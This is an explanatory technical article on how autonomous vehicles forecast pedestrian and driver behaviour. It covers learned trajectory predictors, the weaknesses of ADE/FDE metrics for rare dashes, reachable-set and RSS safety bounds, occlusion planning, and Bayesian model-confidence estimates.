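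The Waymo network draws 64 joint futures and groups them into 12 representative trajectories per road user, each with a probability. Public competitions usually require six. *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* (Knoche, de Geus and Leibe, 2026) reports that most current predictors skip the sampling and produce a fixed number of trajectories directly, each with a confidence score. They are commonly trained with a "winner-takes-all" rule, which corrects only the trajectory closest to what the person actually did.

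Diffusion predictors work differently again. The one that Zhao and Soatto use learns by removing noise. In training, engineers add random noise ε to a recorded trajectory y and adjust the network D to recover the original, by minimising the average of

‖D(y + ε; s, σ) − y‖²

where s is the scene and σ is the amount of noise. To make a forecast, the software starts from pure noise and removes it in stages until a plausible trajectory remains. Different starting noise leads to different futures.

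### Where intention sits in the network

Each of these networks must distinguish a future in which the pedestrian crosses from one in which they wait, though none needs an explicit variable for "intends to cross". Some start from *anchors*, a fixed list of typical trajectories or endpoints, and calculate a probability and an adjustment for each. Others use learned *queries*, vectors that each gather information from the encoded scene and produce one future. Some older designs draw a random *latent code*, a few numbers that determine which future the network produces. In token and diffusion predictors, the futures differ because of the random draws used to generate them.

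Engineers define each named intention in advance, and the car carries its belief about that intention from one moment to the next. A learned predictor's query has no fixed meaning, so the same one may produce "crosses" in one scene and "turns back" in another. The network also calculates its confidences afresh from the last few seconds, so with only 5 s of history it can't distinguish a pedestrian who has waited 6 s from one who has waited a minute.

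Researchers can still look for forecasts inside a network. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to predict where nearby vehicles would be 1 to 4 s later from a driving network's internal vectors. They then altered those vectors to correct a wrong forecast or to create one that put another vehicle in the car's way. The car's plan, which they read with a second probe, changed in 113 of 181 cases across three networks. These networks therefore hold something that works like a forecast, and their plans often depend on it.

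### How a predictor can top the ranking and never forecast a dash

The standard scores measure distance. *Average displacement error* (ADE) is the mean distance between the predicted and actual positions over the whole forecast, and *final displacement error* (FDE) is the distance at the end. For predictors that give K trajectories, researchers usually count only the best one:

minADE = min over k of (1/T) · Σ ‖y_t(k) − ŷ_t‖

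Here y_t(k) is the position in trajectory k at step t, ŷ_t is the true position, and T is the number of steps.

Suppose a test contains 1,000 pedestrians at the kerb, and 999 stay there while one runs into the road at 3 m/s. The runner covers 9 m during the 3 s forecast, so a predictor whose trajectories all stay at the kerb has an average error of about 4.5 m for that person. Predictors A and B each forecast six trajectories per pedestrian. Predictor A uses all six for small variations on staying. Predictor B uses five for staying and one for a dash, so it is slightly less precise about the people who stay.

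| Predictor | minADE for the 999 who stay | minADE for the runner | Average over all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: never forecasts a dash | 0.20 m | 4.5 m | 0.204 m |
| B: always includes a dash | 0.21 m | 0.5 m | 0.210 m |

Predictor A scores better. Missing the runner adds only 4 mm to its average error, so any gain of more than 4 mm on ordinary pedestrians outweighs the miss. If only the most likely trajectory counts (K = 1), a good predictor should forecast "stays" every time.

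The *miss rate* is the share of cases in which no predicted trajectory ends close enough to the true endpoint, for instance within 2 m. It has the same problem, because one runner in 1,000 changes it by only 0.1 percentage points. Best-of-K distances also ignore probabilities, so predictor B would score the same even if it gave the dash a probability of one in a billion.

Waymo's benchmark uses a score called soft mAP, which accounts for confidence and averages over types of movement such as turning left or standing still. Knoche and colleagues point out that soft mAP rewards spreading out the six predicted trajectories, while minFDE rewards concentrating them on the most likely outcome. They propose training the network only to estimate probabilities well, then choosing the best six trajectories for each score. With this method, their predictor got the best results on every score in Waymo's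 benchmark.

Distance scores such as ADE are also only weakly related to how well a car drives, as Da, Isele and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring What Matters* when they ran predictors together with planners in 9,059 scenarios. They argue that accuracy is enough on a quiet motorway, but that at a junction the planner needs to know every manoeuvre that somebody might plausibly make. *Beyond ADE and FDE* (2025) adds that a good average can hide failures on curves and in crowded scenes.

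### Predicting who will cross from camera images

Many researchers work on the simpler problem of predicting whether a pedestrian will cross. *TrajFusionNet+* (2026) describes JAAD and PIE as the two most popular datasets for this task. JAAD has 346 dashboard-camera clips from five places in Europe and North America. PIE has nearly ten times as many frames as JAAD, all filmed in Toronto in clear weather. According to the survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), most of the pedestrians whose intention JAAD records are crossing or about to cross, and PIE labels the intention to cross separately from the act.

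In the standard test, the model gets half a second of video and must answer for a moment 1 to 2 s later. Li, Zhong and Müller (2025), in *Multi-Context Fusion Transformer for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction in Urban Environments*, use four groups of cues:

- the pedestrian's behaviour: walking or standing, looking at the car, nodding, gesturing, direction of movement
- the pedestrian's position in the image
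- the car's own speed or acceleration
- the surroundings: lanes, crossings, traffic lights and signs

On the JAAD subset made up mostly of people who cross or are about to, the model was right 74% of the time with all four groups of cues and 60% with position alone. On PIE, leaving out the car's speed cut accuracy from 90% to 83%. Speed may be a less useful cue in a self-driving car, because the clips were filmed from cars driven by people, who may have slowed because they already expected somebody to cross. Li and colleagues took the cues from the datasets' labels, but a car would have to extract them from its cameras and would make mistakes.

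They then repeated the test with the event 2 to 3 s away:

| Test set | Accuracy 1–2 s ahead | Accuracy 2–3 s ahead |
|---|---|---|
| JAAD, mostly people who cross or are about to | 74% | 68% |
| JAAD, all pedestrians | 93% | 88% |
| PIE | 90% | 85% |

The full JAAD set is easier because it adds 2,100 people who are away from the road and not crossing. In the harder subset, the published error rates imply that about 62% of pedestrians crossed, so a model that always predicted "cross" would be right about 62% of the time. At 2 to 3 s, the real model is only six points more accurate.

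A model with high accuracy can also raise many false alarms. On the full JAAD set at 1 to 2 s, the model identified 99% of the people who crossed, and 73% of its predictions that someone would cross were right. These figures imply that it wrongly predicted a crossing for about 8% of the people who didn't cross. On a street where one pedestrian in 100 crosses, the same error rates would produce about eight false alarms for every real crossing.

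NC State lists sudden changes of behaviour and predictions 2 to 6 s ahead as general weak points of pedestrian models. The standard crossing test cannot show how well a model handles someone who decides to cross in the last second, because the video stops at least a second before the first step. A car on the road keeps tracking the pedestrian and may detect the lean or the step itself, but in the first section's runner example, a car that reacted only to the first step could not stop in time.

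### Rare behaviour and unfamiliar behaviour

A planner may get no warning of a pedestrian's dash for two reasons. The network may assign dashes too low a probability even though the training data contains them, or the data may contain nothing like what the person is doing.

Rare behaviour gets too little probability partly because underestimating it barely raises the training loss. The usual loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to what happened. In principle the network minimises this loss by matching the true frequencies. But if one pedestrian in 1,000 dashes and the network puts the chance at one in 10,000, its average loss is only 0.0014 above the minimum. Treating an even choice as 45–55 adds 0.005, over three times as much. Training therefore does more to improve predictions of common decisions than to correct the tenfold error.

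Sampling can miss a pedestrian's dash even when the model predicts its probability correctly. If that probability is one in 1,000, the dash has about a 6% chance of appearing among 64 samples, and grouping the samples into 6 or 12 trajectories may then remove it.

An obvious remedy is to train the network on more rare examples. Zhao and Soatto accept that this keeps a predictor from missing rare behaviour completely, but say the predictor still underestimates its probability. They instead steer their diffusion predictor towards collisions while the car is driving. *SAIL* (2026) identifies unusual trajectories by how hard they are to predict, how close they come to a collision and how complex the movement is. It reports more accurate forecasts for these cases without losing accuracy overall. Smaller distance errors in rare cases are useful, but they do not show that the probabilities are right.

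Giving rare examples more weight in training cannot help with behaviour that is missing from the data. Vanhoucke's talk slides *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving* list falling skateboarders and toddlers on the loose among the situations that are hard to cover. A network still returns its six trajectories and confidences in these situations, and the output may look no different from a forecast for an ordinary pedestrian. A hostile driver can deliberately seek out situations that the data do not cover.

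*LongComp* (Stoler, Francis and Oh, 2025) measured the effect by hiding parts of a Waymo dataset from a predictor during training. It sorted scenes by what the road user was doing and by what others nearby were doing. When the test combined a familiar situation of each kind in a pairing the predictor had never seen, its error rose by 5.0%. When at least one of the two situations was entirely new, it rose by 14.7%. Changes to the network cut these increases to 2.8% and 11.5%, a reduction of nearly half in the first but only about a fifth in the second. All the hidden scenes came from the same fleet's recordings as the training scenes, so the error could be far larger for somebody who behaves like no one in those recordings.

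### Whether larger models and datasets help

The largest published test comes from Baniodeh and colleagues, who trained 84 models with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters. Their data covered 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles, with Waymo's safety drivers at the wheel. The training loss fell steadily as computing power C increased, along the curve

L(C) = a · C^b + L∞

with b negative, so that the loss approaches a floor L∞. The floor might be the part of human behaviour that nobody can predict. Baniodeh and colleagues think it more likely that it reflects too little data, overlapping training examples and the limited detail that the model receives from perception.

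Larger models also drove better in closed-loop simulation. Waymo's *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving* (2025) concludes that developers can now be certain that more and better data and larger models will improve performance. The study supports this for driving overall but gives much less evidence about rare behaviour. Its failure count combined collisions with drives in which the car made much more or much less progress than the human driver had, so it does not show whether collisions with erratic road users became rarer. Baniodeh and colleagues note that ordinary movements such as driving straight dominate the data. They suspect this is partly why their best models were about 50 times smaller than the best language models trained with the same computing power, because the models need more examples to learn less common movements.

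Drawing more samples while driving also improved coverage of possible futures. With 1,024 samples, a one-in-1,000 dash has a 64% chance of appearing at least once, if the network gives it the right probability.

Jeon and colleagues found less encouraging results with smaller research models trained on public Waymo data. The driving scores of a network trained to imitate human drivers levelled off at about 20,000 training scenes. With more data, the network became better at ignoring distant vehicles but still did not reliably distinguish the one that mattered. In simulated collisions, the probes showed a clear signal for the other vehicle only in the last second before impact. A car travelling at 12 m/s is then at most 12 m from the impact, but needs 18 m to stop in the first section's example.

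The type of network may explain some of that levelling-off. In *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026), planners that output a single trajectory improved more slowly after about 8,000 scenes, while diffusion planners kept improving up to the largest dataset tested.

The choice of data matters as well as the amount. Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, estimated how much each type of scene improved a planner's scores and added the most useful types first. Their planner beat those trained with other selection methods while using up to 80% less data. *OpenLongTail* (2026) turned ordinary videos into artificial multi-camera recordings of rare events. Training on these made planners more robust, but the gain depended on how closely the videos matched the events in the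 test. Waymo (2026) generates simulation scenes that its cars may never have recorded, including a reckless driver leaving the road. Such methods can supply the missing behaviour if engineers think to ask for it and the generated people move as real people would.

Waymo has also published *WOD-E2E*, a benchmark of rare situations. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6.4 million miles of driving logs for it and judged about 0.03% of them to be truly unusual. At that rate, the 5.6 million miles in the scaling study would contain about 1,700 unusual miles, and only some of those would involve erratic people. The benchmark's 4,021 segments include cyclists losing control and pedestrians behaving unexpectedly. Human raters score several possible trajectories for the car in each scene, because more than one response may be good.

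Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, tested three strong planners on 151 scenes from this benchmark. For each scene, human reviewers decided whether the planner's trajectory had a danger or driving fault that the human driver's did not.

| Planner | ADE over 5 s | Scenes with an added fault | Scenes with an added collision risk |
|---|---|---|---|
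| Poutine | 2.44 m | 65% | 17% |
| VMA | 2.46 m | 53% | 16% |
| RAP | 2.62 m | 51% | 9% |

The planner that stayed closest to the human driver on average added faults most often. Many of these faults concerned driving quality, but the planners rank in the same order on collision risk. Sun and colleagues left out scenes whose future was obviously uncertain, so the test probably contains few pedestrians who might run into the road.

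## Bounding what another road user could do

If a predictor assigns a probability of one in 10,000 to a pedestrian dashing into the road, the planner will hardly prepare for it. A different approach ignores probabilities and calculates how far the pedestrian could get. The *forward reachable set* contains every position a road user could occupy at a given time under stated limits on their movement. If the car's planned trajectory never overlaps this set, nothing the road user does within those limits can cause a collision.

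### Everywhere the pedestrian could be

For a pedestrian standing at x₀ who can run at up to v_max in any direction, the set after t seconds is a disc:

R(t) = { x : ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ v_max · t }

In the kerb scene, a car travelling at 12 m/s takes 2.5 s to stop, including the 0.5 s before its brakes act. In that time, a pedestrian who can run at 3 m/s could reach any point in a disc of radius 7.5 m. The near edge of the car's path is 3 m from them. If the path is 2 m wide, the disc covers its full width for about 11 m of road.

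The disc also grows with the planner's lookahead time, from a radius of 12 m at 4 s to 24 m at 8 s. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) note in *Reachability-Based Confidence-Aware Probabilistic Collision Detection in Highway Driving* that engineers usually keep the lookahead short for this reason and recompute the set often.

Suppose the pedestrian could reach the car's path in 1 s, and the planner requires the car to be stationary by then. The brakes take 0.5 s to act, which leaves 0.5 s of braking at 6 m/s², so the car can pass at no more than 3 m/s (11 km/h). On a street with people all along the pavement, 100 m would take 33 s instead of 8.3 s. Somebody standing only 1.5 m from the car's path could be in it after 0.5 s, before the car has begun to slow. The car would have to stop and wait until they walked away, which is the frozen robot again.

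### States with no way out

The forward set is also too cautious about distant road users. At 12 m/s, a car 60 m from the pedestrian would reach them in 5 s, when the disc has a radius of 15 m. A planner that checks "keep going at 12 m/s" against the disc will reject the plan, even though the car doesn't need to brake yet because it can still stop if the pedestrian sets off. Wang and colleagues point out that the forward calculation ignores such reactions.

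A *backward reachable tube* takes the car's reactions into account. Engineers start from the collisions and work backwards to find every state from which the other road user could force one within T seconds, whatever the car did. They treat this as a *zero-sum game*, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The car tries to widen the gap between the two, and the other road user tries to close it. If V(x) is the smallest gap that results when both play perfectly from state x, the tube is

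{ x : V(x) ≤ 0 }

Here x holds the relative positions and speeds of the two road users. Wang and colleagues compute V before the car drives anywhere, by solving the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs differential equation, and store the results in a table. While driving, the car only has to look up its current state. With 100 grid points for each of four quantities, the table has 100 million entries, and each added quantity multiplies that by 100, so building a table for two road users is much easier than building one for a whole street.

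The worked example in the first section gives a slice of such a tube. If the pedestrian can only run straight across and the car can brake but not swerve, a car travelling at 12 m/s may be unable to avoid a collision when it is between 7 m and 18 m away. If the pedestrian can also run towards the car, the far end of that range moves out to about 25 m. A car 60 m away is well outside the tube, so it can keep its speed for roughly another 35 m.

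The car must still slow down before it passes, because the game assumes that the pedestrian will pick the worst possible moment to run. Wang and colleagues object that ordinary traffic is not a pursuit, so they use the tube only as a first check. If two vehicles are outside it, they are safe under the stated limits and the software does nothing more. If they are inside, a neural network forecasts how the other vehicle will accelerate, and the software adds up the probabilities of all the positions in which the two would overlap. If the total exceeds a set threshold, the car brakes hard or swerves. This removes many false alarms, but the guarantee covers only the first check, so in the dangerous cases the car again depends on a learned predictor.

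### Keeping only the actions that are likely enough

Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019), in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, looked for a middle way between the full reachable set and a probabilistic forecast. Their predictor uses probabilities only to sort actions into those that are likely enough and those that are not. For a person in state z, which consists of their position x and the robot's belief b over their intentions, the probability of an action u is

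P(u | z) = Σ P(u | x, λ) · b(λ)

where the sum runs over the possible intentions λ. The predictor keeps the set

U(z) = { u : P(u | z) ≥ δ }

and treats every action in it as equally possible. It moves the simulated person by each of these actions and updates the belief as if the robot had seen that action. Then it works out the set again. A simulated person who has set off towards one goal becomes more likely to continue towards it, so after a while the predictor may drop the option of turning to another goal. This is why it has to track position and belief together. The forecast is every position that the simulated person reaches.

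In the test, a person walked in front of a small ground robot. The robot's model allowed for only two possible goals, but the person walked straight ahead between them. The robot collided with the person when it planned with an ordinary Bayesian predictor, but steered safely around them when it used the δ-set.

The Bayesian predictor can go wrong when a walker heads between two possible goals. Suppose the goals lie 45° to the walker's left and right. In Bansal and colleagues' model, people's headings vary around the direction of their goal with a standard deviation of 45°, so a step straight ahead is about 61% as likely as a step directly towards a goal. Ten steps straight ahead are only 0.61¹⁰, or about 0.7%, as likely as ten steps directly towards a goal, so the predictor gives very little probability to the place where the walker is about to be. The δ-set applies its threshold to each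 step separately. Going straight ahead has a probability density of 0.31 per radian in this example, so it passes a threshold of 0.2 every time.

Bansal and colleagues repeated the demonstration with a real robot and a human participant, whose position a motion-capture system measured 200 times a second. The test convincingly shows how the method handles a missing goal. But it involved only one person walking in a room, so it doesn't measure how often the method would prevent a collision on a street, where the car's own sensors have to find the person.

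The guarantee depends on a condition. If λ* is the person's true intention or way of behaving, then for every action u,

P(u | x, λ*) ≥ δ must imply P(u | z) ≥ δ

The predictor must assign a reasonable probability to every action that this person is reasonably likely to take. The forecast then contains every position the person can reach through such actions. The guarantee doesn't cover actions that are rare even for that person, and it fails if the model assigns too little probability to an action that is likely for them.

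In the kerb scene, the result depends heavily on δ. Suppose the belief implies a 90% chance that the pedestrian waits, a 9.9% chance that they walk across and a 0.1% chance that they run. With δ at 1%, the predictor drops the run. With δ at 0.05%, it keeps the run and treats it as being as possible as waiting, so the car is back to passing at 3 m/s. A learned predictor can easily underestimate the chance of running tenfold, at 0.01%, and then both thresholds exclude it. The δ-set therefore protects against moderately wrong probabilities but not against a model that assigns almost no probability to running.

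The same calculation can show how long a robot must watch somebody before it can plan less cautiously around them. Bansal and colleagues considered a walker who is either rational, and goes nearly straight, or irrational, and moves in random directions. The robot starts out 90% sure that the walker is irrational. If the walker is rational, the robot needs between 3.2 s and 11.2 s to become 90% sure of it. It needs the least time when the person walks straight and the most when they walk steadily 15° off course, which is only just likely enough for a rational walker. A car travelling at 12 m/s covers 38 m in the shorter time and 134 m in the longer one, so it would often pass the pedestrian before becoming that sure. The times also depend on how often the model counts a new observation, which designers choose. Other methods widen or shrink the set according to how well the model has been predicting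 this person, as the next section explains.

### Limits taken from the rules of the road

Human drivers assume that others will behave within reason, rather than guarding against everything that is physically possible. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, a driver-assistance and self-driving technology company, expressed this assumption mathematically. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), interprets the legal duty of care, under which people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. A car that follows RSS should never cause a crash, and should make up for other people's reasonable mistakes where it can.

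The best-known part of RSS is the minimum distance to the vehicle in front:

d = max(0, v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max))

The car behind travels at v_r and the vehicle in front at v_f. The formula assumes that the front vehicle suddenly brakes at b_max. During its response time ρ, the car behind accelerates at a, the worst case, and then brakes at b_min or harder. The first three terms are the distance the car behind needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front vehicle covers while stopping.

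Suppose both vehicles travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 s, the car behind accelerates at up to 3 m/s² and it then brakes at 6 m/s². If the front vehicle can brake at 8 m/s², the distance is

10 + 0.4 + 38.5 − 25 = 23.9 m

The result depends heavily on the assumption about the front vehicle's brakes:

| Hardest braking assumed of the vehicle in front | Required distance | Time gap at 20 m/s |
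|---|---|---|
| 7 m/s² | 20.3 m | 1.0 s |
| 8 m/s² | 23.9 m | 1.2 s |
| 10 m/s² | 28.9 m | 1.4 s |
| No limit (it stops dead) | 48.9 m | 2.4 s |

If the car keeps 23.9 m and the vehicle in front brakes at 10 m/s², in the worst case its gap is 5 m too short and it hits that vehicle at about 28 km/h. But a car that always left 49 m would encourage other drivers to cut in. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the values, because choosing them means deciding what one driver may assume about another.

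When the gap falls below d, the car must make its "proper response", which is to brake at b_min or harder after the response time and continue until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The proof is that two vehicles in the same lane cannot collide without first reaching the distance d, and a proper response from there is enough to prevent a collision. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms this for the lengthwise rule with a theorem prover, software that checks each step of a proof. RSS also takes little computation. The car calculates the braking required for each road user separately and applies the strongest, so it doesn't need a table covering the whole scene.

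Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the rules to sideways movement, junctions and pedestrians. They prove that there would be no collisions if everyone followed the rules. The proof does not cover roads where some people are drunk or where a driver deliberately brakes hard in front of the car.

For pedestrians, the rules depend on who has priority. On a residential street, pedestrians have priority over cars. The safety zone around a person standing there has a radius of only 0.5 m, because RSS assumes that after accelerating at 2 m/s² for 0.5 s they will brake at the same rate. The forward set for the same person had a radius of 7.5 m. On a road with a pavement, the car may have priority, in which case it can assume that a person on the pavement will not suddenly run into the road.

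The runner in the kerb scene falls into this gap. If the car has priority, it may pass at 12 m/s. When the runner steps out 15 m ahead, the car brakes but still hits them at 22 km/h. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a pedestrian steps onto a zebra crossing against a red light when the car is too close to stop, and conclude that the car is not responsible. Their model determines who is to blame, which courts and insurers need to know, but that does not make the pedestrian's injuries any less severe.

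### Which behaviour is foreseeable

IEEE, an engineering association, published standard 2846 in 2022. It lists the minimum assumptions that a safety model must make about other road users, stated as limits on movement such as highest speed or hardest braking. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) explains that these limits should cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, meaning behaviour that is "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

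They then measured such limits in almost three hours of drone recordings from a university campus in Aachen, Germany, taking the highest value they found in each situation. Among 4,416 cases of a pedestrian beside a car's path, nobody moved towards the car faster than 0.22 m/s. Among 1,464 cases of a pedestrian crossing without a crosswalk, the highest speed was 8.24 m/s. With these limits, the distance a person was assumed to be able to move in 2.5 s would jump from 0.55 m to 20.6 m when they stepped off the kerb.

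Neither number is a good basis for a safety limit. The first covers only people whose paths should never cross the car's, so it leaves out anyone who runs into the road. The second is a single maximum, which one tracking error could produce. The crossing pedestrians' highest acceleration was 6.45 m/s², over twice the 3.09 m/s² that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues cite for the sprinter Usain Bolt. Longer recordings would not solve this, because a maximum can only rise as the recordings include more people.

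*Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) points out that the standard includes no procedure for testing whether a car conforms and doesn't specify how the car should behave. It also doesn't guarantee that two conforming vehicles are safe around each other. According to *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024), regulators or manufacturers are supposed to refine the standard's assumptions.

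UN regulators adopted the first global rules for fully automated vehicles on 24 June 2026, and the rules take effect in January 2027 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). According to the automotive security company AUTOCRYPT in *The UN GTR for ADS*, an automated vehicle must be at least as safe as a competent human driver, which includes preventing deaths that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". To address this, the draft adopted in January requires manufacturers to present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, rather than meet a single numerical target, according to the law firm Sidley in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

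Much therefore depends on how manufacturers and regulators interpret "foreseeable" and "preventable". Behaviour can be foreseeable even if it breaks the rules of the road. If one kerbside pedestrian in 100,000 runs out, a large fleet can measure the rate, so a dash seems to meet the IEEE definition. Whether the collision is preventable depends on the car's earlier choice of speed. At 12 m/s the car could not avoid the runner 15 m ahead, but at 8 m/s it could. A manufacturer that treats 12 m/s as given will call the collision unpreventable, and a regulator who thinks a competent driver would have slowed down will disagree.

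### People the car cannot see

When a parked van blocks the car's view, the planner can assume that somebody may be standing just out of sight and calculate a reachable set from the edge of the view. Zheng and colleagues compare this to a driver who gets ready to brake when something blocks the view of a crosswalk. The car moves by the same physics as on an open road, but fewer positions and speeds count as safe.

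Suppose a child runs out at 3 m/s from behind a van parked 1 m from the car's path. The child reaches the path in 0.33 s, before the brakes have acted, so no speed guarantees that the car will have stopped by then. A planner that required that guarantee would never drive past a parked van. Slowing down still helps a lot. If the child appears 10 m ahead, a car travelling at 12 m/s hits them at 35 km/h, while a car travelling at 8 m/s stops 0.7 m short. A child ran out in front of a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, in a crash that the section on crash records describes.

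RSS requires cars to be careful where visibility is limited, but it also lets them exclude "unreasonable" situations. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain that a car pulling out past a building could never merge if it had to allow for a hidden vehicle at any speed, so they assume an upper limit on the speed of hidden vehicles. Similarly, they let the car assume that a child behind a parked car will not jump into the road. These assumptions keep traffic moving, but they give up protection for a child who does jump out.

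Planners can avoid some of the caution without such an assumption by keeping track of what the car has already seen. If the car saw 1 s ago that the pavement behind the van was empty, a person running at 3 m/s can have moved at most 3 m into the hidden area since then. The set of positions a hidden person could occupy therefore starts small and grows with time. *OcclusionCBF* (2026) describes several methods of this kind, most of which check a whole planned trajectory. Its own method uses the set to correct a controller's immediate commands and works with any planner.

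Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026), in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, combine such sets with a planner that looks ahead to what the car will see next. They were responding to three Waymo collisions in 2023 and 2024 in which a bus, a delivery truck and an SUV had hidden the other road user. Each piece of a candidate plan has to pass two tests:

- It must avoid collisions if visible road users move as predicted and nobody emerges.
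- From the end of that piece, the car must still have a fallback, such as full braking, that avoids every position a visible or hidden road user could reach.

If no candidate passes both, the car carries out the fallback it checked in the previous planning cycle, 0.2 s earlier. It therefore always has a safe option, provided it started with one and the reachable sets cover everything other road users could do.

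The team simulated a car approaching the crest of a hill at 14 m/s, with a stationary vehicle hidden on the other side. The car can see 50 m ahead at first and only 15 m at the crest. They compared three versions of the planner:

| Planner | With a vehicle behind the crest | With an empty road |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores hidden vehicles | Cannot stop in time | Keeps its speed |
| Adds a safety check on each plan | Brakes hard and stops just in time | Brakes hard anyway, then speeds up sharply |
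| Plans ahead for the blocked view | Slows early and stops in time | Slows early and smoothly |

The second planner was safe but would be unpleasant to ride in, and a driver following closely might not expect it to brake hard on an empty road. The third did not need to slow by much, because a car that brakes at 5 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 s can stop within 15 m from about 11 m/s. The comparison shows that a planner can avoid much of the drawbacks of worst-case safety if it accounts for the constraint early.

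A crest is an easy case, however, because a stationary vehicle doesn't run into the road. The simulation also had a single lane and perfect perception of everything in view. The sets assume that road users obey traffic rules, so the guarantee doesn't cover a child who runs out from behind a van. To include the child, designers would have to drop the rule-based limits and accept that the car would crawl, or give up the guarantee and weigh the risk.

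Learned planners have a more basic problem with blocked views, because they can lose track of somebody they have already seen. *BeyondSight* (Papais et al., 2026) shows an end-to-end planner, SparseDrive, that dropped a road user as soon as another vehicle hid them, then planned a route through the path they went on to take. The paper's own system kept an estimate of where the hidden road user was and left more room. This helps when a pedestrian walks behind a van in view of the car's sensors, but not when the pedestrian was already hidden as the car turned into the street.

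## Detecting that a model of someone no longer fits

A car that plans around each pedestrian's full reachable set drives too slowly, because it must allow for any of them breaking into a sprint. It can instead start with a narrow forecast for each person and widen it when the person's movements stop matching it. To do this, the software needs a running measure of how well its model fits the person, which it can get from β in the Boltzmann formula.

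### What a low β means

Fisac and colleagues use β to measure how well the model fits a person, not how rational the person is, and call it *model confidence*. When somebody steps around a coffee spill that the model leaves out, β should fall. The robot then forecasts a wider spread of movements and leaves more room, whether the person is drunk, distracted or better informed than the robot. Sarkar and colleagues' objection that a low β can have several causes matters less here, because extra room is a reasonable response to all of them.

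The software assigns a probability to each of several values of β and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every movement, as it does for intentions. Suppose a pedestrian at the kerb has three options, which the model values at 0 for waiting, −1 for walking along the kerb and −3 for stepping out. The software starts with three equally likely values of β, and the pedestrian then steps out.

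| β | Chance of stepping out at this β | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 28% | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 3.5% | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 20 | almost 0 | 0.33 | almost 0 |

Before the pedestrian stepped out, the predicted chance of that action was about 11%, the average over the three rows. Afterwards, the predicted chance of another such action is 25%, and the chance of waiting has dropped from 69% to 41%. The software has stopped relying on the values that made stepping out look unlikely, but this doesn't explain why the pedestrian did it.

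Lowering β can't raise the forecast for stepping out above 33%, because the three options become equally likely as β approaches 0. If the list of options doesn't include running, the model can't forecast a run at any value of β.

As with intentions, a long wait slows the update. If the pedestrian waits through ten observations, the belief settles on β = 20 and the predicted chance of stepping out falls to 0.1%. A step into the road then raises that chance only to 4%. Fisac and colleagues deal with this by moving the belief slightly back towards equal weights between observations, so that old evidence counts for less. If the software moves it a tenth of the way each time, the chance stays at about 2% however long the pedestrian waits, and one step raises it to 22%. The drawback is that the belief never becomes fully certain, so the car leaves ordinary people slightly more room than they need.

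### Sixteen people and a coffee spill

Fisac and colleagues recorded 16 people walking once in each of three settings, for a total of 48 walks. In the first, they went straight to a goal on the robot's list. In the second, they had to avoid a coffee spill missing from the robot's map. In the third, they walked to two listed goals and then back to the start, which was not on the list. The team replayed the walks to a simulated quadcopter that planned its route with β fixed at 0.05, with β fixed at 10, or with a belief over β that it kept updating.

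When the model was complete, all three versions did about equally well. Around the spill, the adaptive version almost always kept a safe distance and reached its destination sooner than the two fixed versions, which both came closer to the person. In the third setting, all three kept similar distances, but the adaptive version was several seconds faster.

Surprisingly, the permanently cautious robot, with β at 0.05, passed closer to people than the adaptive one. This may be because a very wide forecast spreads the probability so thinly that no single spot exceeds the 1% collision limit. The planner may then go straight through an area where the person could well be. If so, a low β does not guarantee that the robot keeps its distance.

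The collision estimate has a related weakness. Calculating the chance of a collision at any point along a route takes too long, so the planner uses the highest chance at any single moment:

P(collision) ≈ max over τ of P(person is in the way at time τ)

Suppose a person might walk into the robot's route in five different ways, each at a different moment and each with a probability of 0.9%. The total risk is 4.5%, but the estimate is only 0.9%, the risk at any one moment, so the route falls within the 1% limit. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate errs "on the side of optimism", but argue that the robot can correct its route as the danger grows because it replans continually. That argument is reasonable for a quadcopter flying at 0.25 m/s, but much less so for a car that needs 18 m to stop.

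The people in the recordings could not react to the quadcopter. A motion-capture system measured their positions about 235 times a second, and a car's sensors would be less precise. Some of the sensor error could look like odd behaviour and lower β even when the person was moving as the model predicted.

### Drivers who respond to the car

In a merge, a model that ignores the car's influence on other drivers will often fit badly, because drivers make room for the car. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) therefore combines model confidence with the Stackelberg game. The car holds a joint belief over the driver's role, leader or follower, and over β, which can be 0.1, 1 or 20.

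The belief determines the size of a backward reachable tube, the set of states from which the driver could force a collision. The software discards any movement of the driver with a probability below 0.001 over the next 2 s. It then finds the range of acceleration and steering in the remaining movements and looks up the tube for that range. If the driver clearly behaves as a follower, the range is narrow and the tube is small. If neither role explains what the driver is doing, β falls, the software can discard hardly any movements, and the tube grows back to full size. A safety controller overrides the planner whenever the car reaches the edge of the tube.

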